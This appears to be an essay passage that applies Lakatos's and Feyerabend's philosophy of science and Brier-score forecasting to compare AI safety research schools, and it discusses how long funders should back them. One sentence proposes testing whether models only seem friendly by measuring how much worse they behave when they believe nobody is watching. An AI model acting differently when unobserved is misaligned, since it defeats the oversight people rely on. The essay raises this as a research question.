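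His favourite example of progress was Halley's comet. In Newton's time, many people thought comets were warnings from an angry God. Edmond Halley used Newton's theory to work out that a comet he had seen would return decades later. It came back in 1758, after both men had died.

Lakatos contrasted this with Marxism, which he thought had never successfully predicted a surprising fact. Marxism had predicted that the working class would become poorer and that the first socialist revolution would happen in the most industrialised society. Workers' living standards rose instead, and the revolution came in Russia. Marxists explained both facts afterwards, for instance by adding a theory of imperialism.

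Newton's followers adjusted their theory too, so Lakatos (1978), in *The methodology of scientific research programmes*, distinguished three kinds of adjustment that are bad signs:

- It predicts nothing new.
- It predicts something new, but nobody confirms any of it.
- It makes successful predictions, but it is a patch that does not follow from the programme's own plan.

An outsider doesn't need to be an expert to use this list. Suppose the long-timeline economic school, the one around Epoch and Mechanize, expected AI to write little software by a certain year, and AI then wrote most of it. If its members replied only that other tasks were still bottlenecks, they would have saved their theory without learning anything. But they might also predict that, because of these bottlenecks, companies would write far more code but release only slightly more software. If somebody then found this pattern,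 their reply would have led to a new fact.

MIRI's supporters face a similar choice when today's models behave well. S.K.'s reply that a weak AI has little reason to rebel only explains what people have already seen. A new prediction that people could safely check would test their view better. For example, someone who thinks models only appear friendly could predict how much worse the models will behave when given evidence that nobody is watching.

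Even experts can take years to recognise a new fact. Niels Bohr's model of the atom implied a formula for the light that hydrogen gives off. Johann Balmer had already found that formula by observation, so at first Bohr seemed only to have explained an old fact. Lakatos thought that after the model's later successes, people could see that Bohr had discovered something new about the atom's energy levels.

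### Keeping score

Lakatos wanted rivals to record their scores and display them publicly at all times. AI safety researchers could do this with forecasts that they register before the outcome and score afterwards. A common rule is the Brier score:

(forecast probability − outcome)²

The outcome is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. If the event happens, someone who gave it an 80% chance scores 0.04 and someone who gave it 30% scores 0.49. Lower scores are better, and a forecaster who always answers 50% scores 0.25. Forecasters get the best expected score by stating the probability they believe.

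It can take many forecasts to tell which of two schools is more accurate. Suppose one school gives each of a series of independent events an 80% chance, another gives each 50%, and the more confident school is right. After about 12 events, the odds an outsider gives in favor of that school should typically have risen tenfold. If it had said 60% instead, and still been right, this would take about 114 events. Forecasts are therefore most useful where schools disagree sharply about the near future.

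In 2022 Christiano and Yudkowsky looked for a prediction on which they disagreed. Christiano put the chance that an AI could win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025 below 8%, and Yudkowsky put it above 16%. In July 2025 experimental systems from OpenAI and Google DeepMind reached gold-medal scores. This favoured Yudkowsky, but only weakly, since he had given the outcome about twice the probability Christiano had. The prediction was also about how quickly AI would improve at mathematics, so it did not test whether agent foundations could make AI safe.

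Forecasts about AGI itself are slow to score. Suppose one school thinks AGI has a 10% chance of arriving in any given year if it has not arrived already, and another thinks the chance is 2%. Five years without AGI should shift the odds towards the more sceptical school by a factor of only about 1.5. If AGI arrived in the first year, the odds would shift towards the other school by a factor of five. Forecasts of extinction are even harder to score, because nobody would be left to check one that came true.

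A school with a slightly worse record can still improve everyone else's forecasts. Suppose two events both happen. The rest of the field gave them chances of 90% and 40%, for an average Brier score of 0.185 (lower is better). A dissenting school gave them 40% and 80%, for a score of 0.200. Averaging the two sets of forecasts gives 65% and 60%, which scores 0.141, better than either. So an outsider should ask both whether a school outscores the rest of the field and whether including its forecasts improves the average, because a school that copies the consensus will match its score without improving it.

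### Two schools, four tests

Agent foundations and the long-timeline economic school have very different kinds of evidence behind them.

| Test | Agent foundations | Long-timeline economic school |
|---|---|---|
| MacIntyre: does it solve problems that a rival cannot solve by the rival's own standards? | **Not yet.** Logical induction answered a hard question about reasoning, but prosaic researchers do not think their own work is failing for lack of it. | **Not yet.** Its members say the case for doom makes no testable predictions about today's models. MIRI's supporters don't think their argument needs to make any. |
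| Kwa: does it solve problems that rivals already consider important? | **Mostly no.** Other researchers admire some of the mathematics but seldom need it for their own problems. | **Partly.** *AI 2027* relies on Epoch's data, but those data would be just as useful if AGI were close. |
| Lakatos: does it predict new facts? | **Hard to apply.** Its main results are theorems, which do not predict how particular AI systems will behave. | **Too early to tell.** Barnett expects AI to automate software work without a surge in progress, and events could soon prove him right or wrong. |
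| Forecasts: does it have a good record? | **Little to score.** The research produces few forecasts. GPT-4 was better than some MIRI staff had expected, but that was a test of their views on AI progress. | **Mixed prospects.** People can score its short-term forecasts now. Nobody can fully score a forecast of AGI in 30 to 40 years before 2055, though recent progress makes it look less likely. |

Neither school clearly passes these tests, but for different reasons. Most of the tests barely apply to agent foundations, so its poor results are more a reason for uncertainty than a sign of error. The economic school makes claims that events can contradict, so it may look worse over the next few years than a school that makes no such claims. Outsiders should give it some credit for taking that risk.

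The tests are also least useful for the questions outsiders care about most, because both schools' most important claims are about AI far more capable than any that exists. An outsider can still ask each school what it expects to see as AI approaches that level, and what would count as evidence against its view. If a school expects nothing unusual until it is too late, it may still be right, but an outsider can judge it only by its arguments.

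### How long may a school ask to be left alone?

New schools are also hard to judge because they have had no time to produce results. Lakatos thought people should shelter a young programme from a powerful established rival for a while. His example was the kinetic theory of heat, which treats heat as the motion of molecules. For decades it seemed to lag behind a theory that described heat without reference to molecules. It overtook that theory only in 1905, when it explained why tiny particles jitter in a liquid. Lakatos suggested asking whether a young programme would count as progress if its rival did not exist.

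Lakatos's friend and critic Paul Feyerabend objected in *Consolations for the Specialist* that "for a while" could mean any length of time. A programme that seems to be degenerating may be about to recover, so Lakatos's standards have practical force only if they come with a time limit. Lakatos never gave one, so Feyerabend called the standards "verbal ornaments". In a later preface to *Against Method*, Feyerabend denied that "anything goes", the phrase often used to summarise his view, was his principle. He called it "the terrified exclamation of a rationalist who takes a closer look at history".

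Lakatos answered that Feyerabend had confused judging a programme with telling people what to do. A scientist can reasonably stay with a degenerating programme even after a rival has overtaken it, because taking a risk is not irrational. But the scientist must not deny the programme's poor record. Lakatos added that scientists who stay would have to work mostly in private, because journals should reject their papers and research foundations should refuse to fund them.

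This answer is weaker than it looks, because somebody has to decide when to stop paying, and in practice that decision is a time limit. If every funder had stopped supporting the kinetic theory ten years before its breakthrough, the breakthrough might have come much later. Lakatos admitted that such decisions needed common sense and a chance to appeal. He and Feyerabend kept arguing in letters, which Matteo Motterlini later edited, but Lakatos died in February 1974 before writing the full reply he had planned.

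In AI safety, editors have little power because anyone can post on a forum, but funders have a great deal because there are so few large ones. A physicist who loses a grant may still receive a university salary, but a small safety group that loses its main funder may have to close. A funder's mistaken refusal therefore does more harm than Lakatos assumed, and an appeal to a second funder is more valuable.

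A school can fairly ask for some freedoms indefinitely, such as not having to debate its basic assumptions at its own meetings, which has almost no effect on other people. But funding without results should have a time limit that the school and its funder agree in advance. For a small theoretical group, three to five years seems reasonable. MIRI worked on its 2017 programme for a little over three years, and Shlegeris thought groups might work separately for five.

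The group should write down at the start what it hopes to have by the end. A few informed outsiders should see the work as it progresses, which MIRI's secrecy prevented. If the results are poor, funders can cut the budget but let one or two people continue, in case everyone else is mistaken, as most geologists were about continental drift.

A large experimental school should get less time to show results, because it uses more money and can test its ideas sooner. Someone who expects AGI within three years can't wait for most theoretical groups to finish and has to judge them on partial results. A school that wants to do something irreversible can't ask others to wait and see whether it was right, because they couldn't undo the action if it was wrong.
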